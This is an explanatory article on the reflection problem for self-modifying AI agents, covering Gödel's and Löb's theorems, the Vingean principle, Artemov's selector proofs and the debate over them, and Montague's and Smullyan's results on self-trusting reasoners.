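# The reflection problem for self-modifying agents: trusting one's own beliefs under Gödel's and Löb's theorems

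## The dilemma of an agent that must trust its own beliefs

The reflection problem, which is open in both mathematical logic and the theory of artificial agents, is how to give an agent enough trust in its own reasoning to act on it without making the agent inconsistent or reckless. It matters most for self-modifying agents, which are programs that can rewrite their own code or build other programs to carry on their work. Before such an agent adopts a new version of itself, it has to judge whether the new version will reason well. Since the new version will usually reason much as the old one does, the agent is largely judging itself. Kurt Gödel in 1931 and Martin Löb in 1955 proved theorems that limit what a consistent reasoner can conclude about its own reliability. From the early 2000s, people concerned with the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) asked what those theorems imply for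 machines that improve themselves.

*Clarification of AI Reflection Problem*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, presents the problem as a dilemma for an agent A that knows it is part of a lawful world, can reason about itself, and can change itself or construct new agents. If A does not believe "A's beliefs reflect reality", it has no reason to copy itself, since each copy would act on beliefs that A has no grounds to trust. It also has no reason to think for longer or improve its reasoning, because this would only produce more beliefs it cannot trust, and acting on them might do more harm than good. If A does believe "A's beliefs reflect reality", it runs into trouble over whether to believe the sentence Q, which is "A does not believe Q".

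Self-trust here means an agent's general belief that whatever it believes, or will believe, is true or reliable. An agent without it could still have good grounds for trusting its opinions on chess or the weather, and might well copy itself for those purposes. So the case against the distrustful agent, unlike the proof against the trusting agent, is an informal argument about motives, and it leaves room for an agent that trusts itself only on some subjects.

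### The sentence Q

B(φ) means "A believes φ", where φ is any sentence. Q is then equivalent to "not B(Q)". Because A trusts its own beliefs, it believes "if B(φ), then φ" for every φ, including Q. Each line below is a conclusion that A itself reaches.

1. *Q if and only if not B(Q).* A understands what Q means. For this it needs a language in which it can refer to its own sentences and its own beliefs.
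2. *If B(Q), then Q.* This is self-trust, applied to Q.
3. *If B(Q), then not B(Q).* A joins line 2 to one half of line 1, "if Q, then not B(Q)". It needs only the ability to chain two conditionals.
4. *Not B(Q).* A statement that implies its own negation is false. This is again elementary logic.
5. *Q.* A applies the other half of line 1, "if not B(Q), then Q", to line 4.
6. *B(Q).* A came to believe Q at line 5, and A notices that it did. This step needs positive introspection, the assumption that an agent which believes φ also believes that it believes φ.
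7. *Contradiction.* Line 4 is "not B(Q)" and line 6 is "B(Q)".

These abilities are ordinary. A has to draw simple consequences from its beliefs and be aware of what it believes, as an agent that plans its own improvement presumably is.

Without introspection, A avoids the contradiction but is still mistaken. The argument stops at line 5, and A still believes Q. Since Q is the claim that A does not believe Q, Q is false. Line 2 then has a true "if" part and a false "then" part, which makes A's self-trust mistaken about Q.

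The argument cannot proceed without line 2. An agent whose beliefs are all true but which has no general self-trust cannot believe Q, because Q would then be false. So it does not believe Q, and Q is true. An onlooker can reason this way by assuming that all of the agent's beliefs are true, but the agent cannot assume this about itself.

Ignorance of one odd sentence would matter little, but Löb's theorem shows that a designer cannot preserve self-trust just by exempting Q and similar sentences. A reasoner of this kind that believes "if I believe φ, then φ" already believes φ, whether φ is a contrived sentence or the claim that a certain bridge will hold.

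### Successors and the Vingean principle

A successor is the agent that results when an agent rewrites itself or builds another agent to act for it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that there is no deep difference between these two cases, because when an agent is part of the world, its future self is just another part of that world. For such an agent, preserving its own goals is the same task as building a successor that shares them.

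Trusting a successor then amounts to trusting oneself. The successor will act on its conclusions, so its maker wants them to be true. It reaches them by the maker's own methods, perhaps with more speed or memory, so believing that they will be true means believing that the maker's methods lead to true conclusions. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe this as the argument one would like an agent to be able to make: the successor reasons as I do, my reasoning is sound, so the successor's is sound too. The premise that my own reasoning is sound is the one that led A into contradiction.

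A maker that wants a smarter successor cannot avoid that premise by working out in advance everything the successor would do and approving the design only if each action looked good. Soares and Fallenstein point out that if the maker could check what the successor would do in every situation, it would already know all the successor's actions, and the successor would not be any smarter than its maker. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this observation the "Vingean principle" in 2013, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves. An agent must therefore reason about a smarter successor's actions in general terms.

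The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains that anyone who could predict Deep Blue's exact moves could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have known its moves. Yet they had good reason to run the machine. According to Yudkowsky, in *Vingean reflection*, they understood how it searched through possible continuations of a game, which gave them a justified, abstract belief that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively to that end. They could therefore become more confident of a game's result even as they became less able to predict the next move.

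A reader of the Arbital entry objected that a patient person could predict Deep Blue's moves by carrying out all of its computations by hand. That is true, and it shows that the principle concerns agents with limited time. A maker that runs its successor's whole computation has already done the successor's thinking, so it gains nothing by delegating.

Everyday decisions have the same structure. Demski and Garrabrant describe a driver who plans a route through an unfamiliar city without planning each step, and relies on a future self to handle the rest. Yudkowsky gives the example of a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. The player cannot know in advance what those thoughts will be, or there would be no need to think them, but would not take the minute if they expected to use it looking for ways to lose. An agent that never modifies its own code therefore still needs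 some self-trust to make plans.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other when it has the chance. A person can be either the trusting agent or the trusted one. Humans deciding whether to rely on an AI system are in the maker's position, and an AI system that leaves humans free to pursue their own actions is trusting them.

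Under the Vingean principle, the maker has to prove that in every position, whatever move the successor picks is at least as good as the one a simpler program would have made. It cannot approve the moves one by one ("in this position it will move the rook, and that is good"). If the successor picks its moves by proving that they are good, the maker needs a general guarantee that what the successor proves is true.

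### Why researchers study idealised agents

Most of the early work on the problem concerns agents that act only on formal proofs, though the researchers did not expect anyone to build such an agent. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) call the idea that an agent reasons about its surroundings through formal logic "not a realistic assumption". MIRI's *New report*, which announced a later paper by the same two researchers, says real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs.

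Fallenstein and Soares give two reasons for starting with formal logic. First, although it is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, it suits reasoning about source code, and they expect self-improving systems to use some form of it whenever they need very high confidence in a property of a future version. Soares and Fallenstein add that people already use formal methods for software such as autopilots, where failure can kill people. Second, the difficulties seem likely to have counterparts in systems that do not use proofs. There was some evidence for this, since one system that replaced proofs with probabilities to avoid the difficulties turned out to have a paradox of almost the same form.

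Another argument for studying agents that rely on proofs is the lack of alternatives. The usual model of a rational agent computes the expected value of each option and picks the best. In its classical form, this model assumes that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant note that such an agent cannot know that its future self will act rationally without also knowing which policy that self will follow. The Vingean principle excludes this foresight. An agent that relies on proofs does better, because it can prove a general fact about a program without computing each of the program's outputs. MIRI regarded proof-based agents as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

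Soares and Fallenstein compare the role of such models to that of early chess theory. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal chess as a search through the complete tree of possible games. No computer can complete that search, but without the idea of the tree it would be hard to explain why any practical shortcut deserves confidence. The analogy supports studying ideal agents in general, but it does not establish that proof-based agents are the right ideal. The evidence from probabilistic systems is more relevant to that question.

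The argument for requiring high confidence is that if people build a system that then improves itself far beyond human ability, the outcome depends on whether the first system reasoned correctly about its changes. Errors could also accumulate. If each rewrite carried an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a serious and lasting mistake, an agent would have only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a thousand rewrites without one. *Clarification of AI Reflection Problem* adds that mistaken beliefs can be as dangerous as altered values, since an agent with false beliefs about logic might fail to carry its values into the next version.

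Not everyone found this persuasive. Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* starts from an agent that estimates things as well as humans do. It argues that such an agent would treat the value of creating a successor as one more empirical quantity, which it would not predictably overrate or underrate, and so would give that option its proper weight. The essay is mostly sceptical of the argument from long chains of rewrites. The disagreement is about whether an agent can act well on good estimates without holding any general belief about how good its estimates are. If it can, the dilemma matters much less in practice. Proof-based models cannot settle that question, because the agents in them approve only what they have proved.

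### The logical vocabulary

A **formal theory** consists of a language with an exact grammar, a set of axioms, and rules for drawing conclusions. A **proof** in the theory is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. A simple program can check whether a list is a proof.

**Peano arithmetic (PA)** is the standard formal theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has a symbol S for "the next number after", so S(0) is 1 and S(S(0)) is 2. Two of its axioms are x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y). Together they prove that 1 + 1 = 2, because S(0) + S(0) equals S(S(0) + 0) by the second axiom, which equals S(S(0)) by the first. Other axioms govern multiplication and allow proof by induction, the rule that every number has a property if 0 has it and if, whenever a number has it, the next number does too.

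**ZFC**, short for Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, is a much stronger theory than PA, and mathematicians can do nearly all ordinary mathematics in it. Its axioms are about sets. One axiom, for example, is that for any two sets there is a set with just those two as members. ZFC proves everything about numbers that PA proves, and it also proves that PA is consistent.

PA can express facts about proofs because we can code sentences as numbers. Let 1 stand for "0" and 2 for "=". The sentence "0 = 0" then becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1, which we code as 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factorising 90 recovers the exponents and therefore the sentence. A proof is a list of sentences, so it has a code number too. PA can then express "x is the code of a proof of the sentence with code y" as a relation between numbers.

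This lets us define the **provability box**. We write □φ for the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a proof of φ in the theory". For instance, □(1 + 1 = 2) is true because the short proof above has a code. In belief logics, □φ means "the agent believes φ", so the box corresponds to B in the argument about Q.

A theory is **consistent** if it proves no contradiction. An inconsistent theory is useless to an agent that acts on proofs, because in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, including the claim that any given action is the best one. A theory is **sound** if all its theorems are true; for arithmetic, this means true of the ordinary whole numbers. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can be unsound. Commenters on *AI reflection problem*, another forum post, discuss the example of PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent,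 the new axiom is false, but the extended theory is still consistent, since Gödel showed that PA cannot refute the axiom. An agent that reasoned with this theory would never contradict itself, but it would always believe, falsely, that PA proves 0 = 1.

The **soundness schema** is the collection of all sentences "if □φ, then φ". Logicians also call it a reflection principle, and *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) uses that name for the version it adds to a theorem-proving program. No single sentence can express "whatever is provable is true", because the language of arithmetic cannot define "true" for its own sentences. Some members of the schema look harmless, such as "if □(1 + 1 = 2), then 1 + 1 = 2". The member "if □(0 = 1), then 0 = 1" is much stronger. Since 0 = 1 is false, it amounts to the claim that 0 = 1 has no proof, which means that the theory is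 consistent.

*AI reflection problem* takes this schema as the obvious way to express an AI's trust in its own proofs, and reports that adding it to a theory such as PA makes every statement provable. This happens when the box refers to the enlarged theory, as it must if the schema is to express self-trust. If the box refers only to proofs in PA, adding the schema to PA is safe because PA is sound, but the new axioms then don't cover proofs that use them.

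Q is a **fixed-point sentence**, meaning one that is provably equivalent to a statement about its own provability or about belief in it. Its apparent circularity is harmless, as an English version shows: "makes a sentence that A does not believe when put after its own quotation" makes a sentence that A does not believe when put after its own quotation. The quoted words are only a phrase, but putting that phrase after its own quotation produces the whole sentence, which is therefore about itself without containing the words "this sentence". In arithmetic, code numbers replace quotations, and a calculation on codes replaces "put after". For any property of code numbers that PA can express, this method yields a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence's own code has the property. For the property "no number codes a proof of the sentence with this code", it yields a sentence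 G for which PA proves "G if and only if not □G".

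## What Gödel and Löb proved about self-trust, 1931 to 1955

### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

In 1931 Gödel showed that arithmetic is incomplete, using a sentence G that is provably equivalent to "G is not provable". Let T be any consistent theory that contains PA and whose axioms a program can recognise. Suppose T proved G. A program could then check the proof, and PA can reproduce any such check as a calculation on code numbers, so T would also prove □G. But T proves "if G, then not □G", so T would prove a contradiction. Since T is consistent, it does not prove G. G is therefore true, because it is equivalent to the claim that T does not prove it.

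At the end of the same paper, Gödel observed that T can reproduce this argument, because the argument concerns only finite strings of symbols. So T proves "if T is consistent, then not □G", where "T is consistent" is the arithmetical sentence "not □(0 = 1)". If T also proved "T is consistent", it would prove "not □G", and from this it would prove G, which no consistent T can do. A consistent theory of this kind therefore does not prove its own consistency, which is **Gödel's second incompleteness theorem**.

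Gödel only outlined the proof. The laborious part is confirming that T can reproduce the argument. According to *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a textbook chapter, David Hilbert and Paul Bernays listed the requirements for this in 1939, and Löb later reduced them to three conditions on the provability box.

- **Necessitation.** If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. A reasoner of this kind can always confirm that it has reached a conclusion once it has reached it. PA meets the condition because a proof has a code number, and PA can verify by calculation that this number codes a proof of φ.
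- **Distribution.** T proves "if □(if φ, then ψ) and □φ, then □ψ". The reasoner knows that it can draw elementary consequences. To get a proof of ψ, one writes the two given proofs one after the other and adds ψ as a last line.
- **Positive introspection.** T proves "if □φ, then □□φ". The reasoner knows that whatever it can prove, it can also prove to be provable. Necessitation is a fact about T that an onlooker can establish, whereas positive introspection requires T to prove that fact about itself. For PA the verification takes about a dozen pages.

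None of these conditions mentions truth or allows a step from □φ to φ. They are so weak that all three would hold even if □φ meant only "φ is a sentence". Gödel's theorem would then mean only that a consistent T does not prove "0 = 1 is not a sentence", which is unsurprising. The results below apply to any notion that meets the conditions, so they also apply to belief when a reasoner's beliefs behave like theorems.

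### Henkin's question and Löb's theorem

The fixed-point method that produces Gödel's sentence also produces a sentence H for which T proves "H if and only if □H", so H is equivalent to its own provability rather than its own unprovability. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether T proves H. Gödel's reasoning does not answer this, because H is true if T proves it and false if T does not, and neither case leads to a contradiction.

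Löb answered in 1955 that T does prove H. He derived this from a general result, now called **Löb's theorem**: if T proves "if □φ, then φ", then T proves φ. The theorem applies to Henkin's sentence because "if □H, then H" is one half of the equivalence that defines H.

To prove the theorem, suppose that T proves □φ → φ for some sentence φ, where → means "if … then". Let L be the fixed-point sentence "if L is provable, then φ". Every line below is a theorem of T.

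1. *L if and only if (□L → φ).* The fixed-point method guarantees this.
2. *□(L → (□L → φ)).* This is necessitation, applied to one half of line 1.
3. *□L → □(□L → φ).* This follows from line 2 by distribution.
4. *□L → (□□L → □φ).* Distribution again, applied to the right-hand side of line 3.
5. *□L → □□L.* This is positive introspection.
6. *□L → □φ.* Lines 4 and 5 give this by ordinary logic.
7. *□φ → φ.* This is the supposition about φ.
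8. *□L → φ.* Chain lines 6 and 7 together.
9. *L.* Line 8 is what L is equivalent to, by line 1.
10. *□L.* This is necessitation, applied to line 9.
11. *φ.* Lines 8 and 10 give this.

The first six lines hold for every φ, including false ones, because they only relate the provability of L to the provability of φ. The supposition in line 7 allows the step from "φ is provable" to φ itself.

The proof has the same shape as Curry's paradox, a faulty argument that seems to show that Santa Claus exists. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then Santa Claus exists". Assume that S is true. Then if S is true, Santa Claus exists, and S is true by assumption, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if S is true, then Santa Claus exists. That is S itself, so S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

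Löb's proof replaces "true" in Curry's argument with "provable". Curry's argument moves freely between "S is true" and S, for any sentence S. No formula of arithmetic behaves this way, and provability allows only the step from a proved sentence to the claim that it is provable. The opposite step, from "S is provable" to S, needs a separate assumption. Line 7 supplies it for φ alone, so the result is a theorem instead of a paradox. If T proved "if S is provable, then S" for every sentence S, it would prove every sentence and so be inconsistent.

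Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's. Take φ to be 0 = 1 and suppose that T proves its own consistency. That amounts to proving "if □(0 = 1), then 0 = 1", so by Löb's theorem T proves 0 = 1 and is inconsistent.

### Trust in each proof and trust in all proofs

The converse of Löb's theorem is trivial. If T proves φ, it also proves "if □φ, then φ", because any conditional with a provable "then" part is provable. Together with Löb's theorem, this means that a consistent T proves exactly those members of the soundness schema whose φ it already proves. Those members are useless, because T proves φ without them. If φ is an unsettled conjecture, a mathematician who found a proof in PA of "if PA proves the conjecture, then it is true" would also have proved the conjecture.

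Particular proofs cause no such difficulty. For any given number n and any sentence φ, T proves "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ". If n codes a proof of φ, then φ is a theorem of T and the conditional follows from it. If n does not, T can prove this by calculation, and the conditional follows because its "if" part is false. In *Non-Compact Proofs*, Artemov (2025) calls this principle explicit reflection and traces it to a lecture Gödel gave in 1938. PA can even prove that it proves every conditional of this form, as Gadsby (2025) explains in *Properties of Selector Proofs*. But unless PA already proves φ, it cannot prove the single sentence "for every n, if n codes a proof of φ, then φ", which is equivalent to "if □φ, then φ".

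So a reasoner that uses PA can accept any particular proof it is given, but cannot assert in advance that all its proofs have true conclusions. **Goodstein sequences** show the same gap in a statement about ordinary numbers. To build one, we write the starting number as a sum of powers of 2, write the exponents in the same way, and continue until no number larger than 2 appears. We then change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1 to get the next term. We write that result in terms of 3 in the same way, change every 3 to a 4, subtract 1, and so on.

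The sequence that starts with 3 is short: 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. In the sequence that starts with 4, the second term is 3³ − 1 = 26, because 4 is 2². Since 26 is 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2, the third term is 2 × 4² + 2 × 4 + 2 − 1 = 41. The next two terms are 60 and 83. The sequence eventually reaches 0, but the number of steps has more than 121 million digits.

Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence ends at 0. His proof uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers into the infinite, starting with ω, the first ordinal after all the whole numbers. He replaced the base with ω in each term, so 4 becomes ω^ω, 26 becomes ω² × 2 + ω × 2 + 2, and 41 becomes ω² × 2 + ω × 2 + 1. Changing the base does not change the ordinal, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller. A sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever, so the original sequence must end.

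For each starting number, this argument uses only ordinals up to a tower of ω's of some fixed height, and PA can justify the argument up to any fixed height. Gadsby notes that PA can also prove that this method works for every starting number. PA therefore proves "for every n, PA proves that the n-th sequence ends". But taller towers require induction on more complicated formulas, so no finite set of PA's axioms covers all of them. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove "for every n, the n-th sequence ends".

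The missing step is "for every n, if PA proves that the n-th sequence ends, then it ends". Anyone who trusts PA will accept this step and conclude that all the sequences end. Now suppose an agent that acts only on proofs in PA is deciding whether to install a program that takes a number from a user and runs its Goodstein sequence to the end. The agent can prove that, whatever number the user enters, PA proves the program will stop, but it cannot prove beforehand that the program always stops.

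### Two misreadings

Gödel's second theorem gives no reason to doubt PA or any other theory, because it holds for every consistent theory of the relevant kind, including those whose axioms are all plainly true. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that states its own consistency, so a theory that meets the three conditions is consistent exactly when it cannot prove its own consistency. In a 1951 lecture, which the textbook chapter quotes, Gödel drew a conclusion about people who claim to have listed all of mathematics. If they see that their axioms are correct, they also see that the axioms are consistent, and so they know something that does not follow from those axioms. They can add that knowledge as a further axiom, but the enlarged theory again fails to prove its own consistency, however many times they repeat the step.

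A theory's proof of its own consistency would give no reason to believe the theory consistent, as *The Unprovability of Consistency* points out, because every inconsistent theory that can express its consistency also proves it. So it is also a misreading to say that Gödel's theorem deprives us of good evidence for consistency. The theorem ruled out Hilbert's more ambitious hope of justifying strong theories such as set theory by proving their consistency in a much weaker theory about finite strings of symbols. If ZFC cannot prove its own consistency, no part of ZFC can prove it either. A stronger theory can, but its proof will hardly reassure somebody who doubts ZFC.

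An agent that wants to improve itself therefore lacks the general guarantee it needs before it can rely on what a successor will prove. It loses nothing by lacking a certificate of its own good reasoning, since that certificate would have been worthless.

### Artemov's argument that PA proves its consistency

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, accepts the mathematics of Gödel's second theorem, which shows that PA does not prove Con(PA), the sentence "for every x, x is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1". He argues that it does not follow, as nearly everyone believes, that PA cannot prove that it is consistent. He first made the case in a preprint, *The Provability of Consistency* (2019), and published a shorter version in the *Journal of Logic and Computation* in 2025.

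*Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2024) treats consistency as an endless series of separate claims: 0 is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1, 1 is not the code of such a proof, and so on. Con(PA) is a stronger claim. The axioms of PA are true of the whole numbers, but also of other structures that contain additional, infinitely large "numbers". In some of these structures Con(PA) is false, because one of the infinite objects meets the formal definition of a code for a proof of 0 = 1. No such object codes an actual proof, since actual proofs are finite. Artemov calls it a "strengthening fallacy" to conclude that consistency is unprovable because Con(PA) is unprovable.

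He then proposes that proving an infinite series of claims in PA takes a **selector proof**, which has two parts. The selector is a simple program that takes a number n and produces a proof in PA of the n-th claim. The verifier is one ordinary proof in PA that the selector succeeds for every n. Mathematicians use such proofs without remarking on it. For example, to show that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial, they give a method for calculating the coefficients and argue that it always works.

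For consistency, the selector takes any proof D in PA and finds a level of complexity high enough to cover every sentence in D. PA cannot define truth for all arithmetical sentences, but it can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity, and the selector uses the definition for that level. It then constructs a proof in PA that every line of D is true in this restricted sense, that 0 = 1 is not, and therefore that 0 = 1 does not occur in D. PA proves that this procedure works for every D.

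This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the selector's proofs use more and more of PA's axioms as D becomes more complicated. Gadsby showed that if all the proofs used only some finite set of the axioms, PA would prove Con(PA). Artemov concludes that Gödel's theorem rules out only consistency proofs of this restricted kind, which he calls compact. Gadsby lists PA's consistency alongside Goodstein's theorem as statements that PA can prove by a selector but not as a single sentence.

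### The replies

*Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020), a survey, credited Artemov with vindicating Hilbert's programme "to some extent". Others doubted that Artemov's work was new. In *Forward: Provability of Consistency*, posted to a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, Chow (2019) replied that logicians had long known results of this type. For example, set theory proves that any finite selection of its own axioms has a model, and PA proves the consistency of larger and larger fragments of itself. Chow saw no new philosophical insight in presenting such facts as a proof of consistency.

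Richard Kimberly Heck, a philosopher at Brown University, made a more damaging objection, which Artemov quoted in full in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019). It concerns the claim that T proves, for each n, that n is not the code of a T-proof of 0 = 1. Heck showed that a fragment of PA proves this claim for every T that contains a little arithmetic, even an inconsistent T such as PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom. If T is inconsistent, it proves everything, including that n is not the code of such a proof. If T is consistent, then n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1, and T can prove this by calculation.

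Artemov answered that Heck had misunderstood him and was analysing a notion that Artemov himself had rejected. Heck (2019) responded, under the same title, that Artemov's proof was just an informal proof of an informal version of that notion.

Artemov concedes part of the point in later work. His 2024 paper describes a selector that uses Heck's two cases: given n, it checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1, and if so, it uses that contradiction to derive the statement that n codes no such proof. Artemov agrees that this selector meets his formal definition but calls its output a "fake proof". He holds that a genuine consistency proof also needs an informal mathematical argument that the selector faithfully copies. In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), he defends this requirement by observing that the traditional view needs an informal judgement too. Logicians have contrived sentences that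 resemble Con(PA) and that PA proves easily, and only a judgement about meaning rules them out.

The defence is fair within its limits, but it moves the evidence for consistency outside the formal proof. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, proves without assuming that the theory is consistent that every sufficiently strong theory has a selector proof of its own consistency scheme. Grobner ranks selector proofs above checking the claims one at a time and below a general principle that whatever is provable is true. He adds that Pavel Pudlák's 1986 work on the lengths of proofs already contained most of the mathematical substance.

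Gadsby, who takes no side in the philosophical dispute, shows that a theory T has a selector proof that a theory W is consistent exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". The weakness is plainest when W is T itself, because T then only has to prove the empty statement "if T is consistent, then T is consistent". The result also implies that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA). If it had one, PA + Con(PA) would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire had independently noticed this limit in 2019.

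### What a selector proof would give an agent

Artemov makes large claims for his result. In his 2026 paper, he holds that it removes a supposed logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves. In his slides for a workshop in Bern, *Two Models of Consistency* (2026), he writes that the scheme provides "internal trust" and that a system can be aware of its own consistency. He also argues that a person who doubts a theory no longer has to worry about infinitely many possible proofs, because checking one finite selector proof is enough.

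A selector proof is not enough for an agent that must decide whether to rely on a successor. Checking the proof confirms that for every n there is a proof that n codes no contradiction, but by Grobner's theorem an inconsistent theory passes the same check. To conclude that there are no contradictions, the agent must already believe what the theory proves about such matters. Artemov himself wrote in 2024 that the value of the proof depends on how much one already trusts the theory.

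The agent also cannot prove the separate claims as a single statement. *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (Artemov, 2025) shows that PA can express "every sentence in the consistency scheme is true" and that PA proves this sentence equivalent to Con(PA). So if the agent tries to state its trust as a single belief that it can use in planning, that belief is equivalent to the sentence Gödel showed to be unprovable. Löb's theorem also still applies, because selector proofs add no new theorems to PA. For any φ that PA does not prove, "if □φ, then φ" remains unprovable.

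Even Con(PA) would give the agent only part of what it needs. Over a weak base theory, the consistency of T is equivalent to the truth of everything T proves of the form "every x has property P", where P is checkable. That would cover a successor's proof that a program will never overwrite a certain file, but not a proof that a program will eventually finish its task. For example, PA with the added false axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, yet it proves that a search for a contradiction in PA will eventually succeed.

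With a selector, an agent could take each proof its successor produced and show that this particular proof does not end in 0 = 1. Explicit reflection already allowed the agent to endorse any proof it had in hand. In both cases, the agent must wait for the successor's proofs and examine them one by one. Under the Vingean principle, an agent cannot do this in advance for a successor smarter than itself.

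## From proof systems to believers, 1963 to 2024

Gödel's and Löb's theorems are about proof, but an agent might instead form its beliefs from observation, memory or testimony. Logicians who studied knowledge and belief found that a reasoner still runs into the same difficulty once it has a few ordinary abilities and can form sentences about its own knowledge or beliefs.

### The knower paradox and Montague's theorem

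A teacher tells a class that there will be an exam one day next week, and that nobody will know the evening before that it is coming. The students rule out Friday, since they would know by Thursday evening. They then rule out Thursday in the same way, and so on back to Monday, and conclude that there can be no exam. The exam comes on Wednesday and surprises them. In 1960 David Kaplan and Richard Montague reduced this puzzle to the paradox of the knower, which in its simplest version needs only a sentence equivalent to the claim that nobody knows it. Montague later used the paradox against theories of necessity, as Patrick Grim recounts in *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower* (1988).

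Montague's theorem of 1963 makes the paradox precise. We write K(φ) for "the agent knows φ" and make three assumptions about a theory that describes the agent.

- **Truth.** For every φ, the theory proves "if K(φ), then φ".
- **Necessitation.** If the theory proves φ, then it proves K(φ).
- **Self-reference.** There is a sentence D for which the theory proves "D if and only if not K(D)".

The contradiction takes five lines.

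1. *If K(D), then D.* This is truth, applied to D.
2. *If K(D), then not K(D).* Line 1 and the equivalence for D give this.
3. *Not K(D).* Line 2 derives the opposite of K(D) from K(D).
4. *D.* By the equivalence, D follows from line 3.
5. *K(D).* This is necessitation, applied to line 4, and it contradicts line 3.

In *Languages with Self-Reference II*, Perlis (1988) gives a short proof of this kind and points out that it needs no other principle about knowledge. The proof follows the earlier argument about Q, but uses necessitation instead of positive introspection at the end. The agent therefore only has to know what the theory proves; it doesn't have to examine its own mind or even draw inferences. The argument also doesn't depend on how the agent acquires its knowledge. Montague was writing about necessity, which also seems to guarantee truth and to apply to every theorem.

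Although beliefs can be false, Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that belief does not escape the problem if the agent trusts itself. As Perlis lists Thomason's conditions, the agent believes arithmetic and all logical truths, its beliefs obey distribution and positive introspection, and for every φ it believes "if I believe φ, then φ". Such an agent believes every sentence, so its beliefs are worthless. Unlike Montague's theorem, this result does not make the onlooker's theory inconsistent.

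### Smullyan's reasoners

In *Logicians Who Reason about Themselves* (1986), the logician Raymond Smullyan drew a parallel between a reasoner who believes propositions and a mathematical system that proves them. If "provable" and "believed" obey the same rules, then every theorem derived from those rules holds for both, which is why results about proof carry over to belief so easily. His puzzle book *Forever Undecided* (1987) develops the parallel on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie.

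A native of the island tells a visiting reasoner, "You will never believe that I am a knight." If the reasoner accepts the rules of the island, it then believes "he is a knight if and only if I never believe that he is". This is a fixed-point sentence, obtained without coding sentences as numbers. The reasoner's further conclusions depend on how much it understands about its own beliefs and on what it assumes about its own reliability.

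| Reasoner | Abilities | Belief about itself | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Believes every truth of elementary logic, and believes q whenever it believes p and "if p, then q" | "Whatever I believe is true" | It believes something while also believing that it does not believe it |
| Type 1* | Also, when it believes "if p, then q", believes "if I believe p, I will believe q" | "I will never believe something while believing that I don't" | It does exactly that |
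| Type 3 | Also believes that its beliefs obey distribution, and believes that it believes p whenever it believes p | The same | It becomes inconsistent |
| Type 4 | Also believes "if I believe p, I will believe that I believe p" | "I am consistent" | It becomes inconsistent |

A type 2 reasoner, which the table leaves out, shares the type 3 reasoner's belief about distribution but may believe something without believing that it does. A type 4 reasoner meets all three of Löb's conditions.

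The last row is Gödel's second theorem stated in terms of belief. The type 4 reasoner argues, "Suppose I come to believe that the speaker is a knight. Then I will believe what he said, which is that I don't believe he is a knight. But I will also believe that I do believe it, so I will be inconsistent. I am consistent, so I will never believe that he is a knight. That is what he said, so he is a knight." The reasoner now believes that he is a knight and knows that it believes this, which contradicts its earlier conclusion that it never would.

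Reasoners further down the table understand more about themselves, but it takes less self-trust to get them into trouble. A type 1 reasoner gets into trouble if it believes it is infallible, though it need not contradict itself. A type 4 reasoner cannot safely assume even that it is consistent. This is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to make an agent more trustworthy by improving its understanding of its own reasoning.

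*Forever Undecided* presents Löb's theorem through a story about a medical cure. A type 4 reasoner trusts its doctor, who says that the cure will work if the reasoner believes that it will. The reasoner has no evidence that it will ever believe this. Then a native, who may be lying, says, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work." The reasoner can now go through Löb's proof with "believe" in place of "prove" and come to believe that the cure will work, which means that it does work if the doctor was right.

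Smullyan calls a reasoner **modest** if it believes "if I believe p, then p" only when it already believes p. Löb's theorem states that a type 4 reasoner is modest if it has a suitable fixed-point sentence for every proposition. A type 4 reasoner is modest exactly when it believes it is modest, so it can safely accept this general fact about its own reliability. It still cannot accept its own consistency, because Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's for belief as it does for proof.

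These reasoners are idealised. *Forever Undecided* concedes that believing every truth of elementary logic implies "something like immortality", since there are infinitely many such truths. But each argument above uses only a handful of them, so a reasoner with a limited lifespan could also carry it out.

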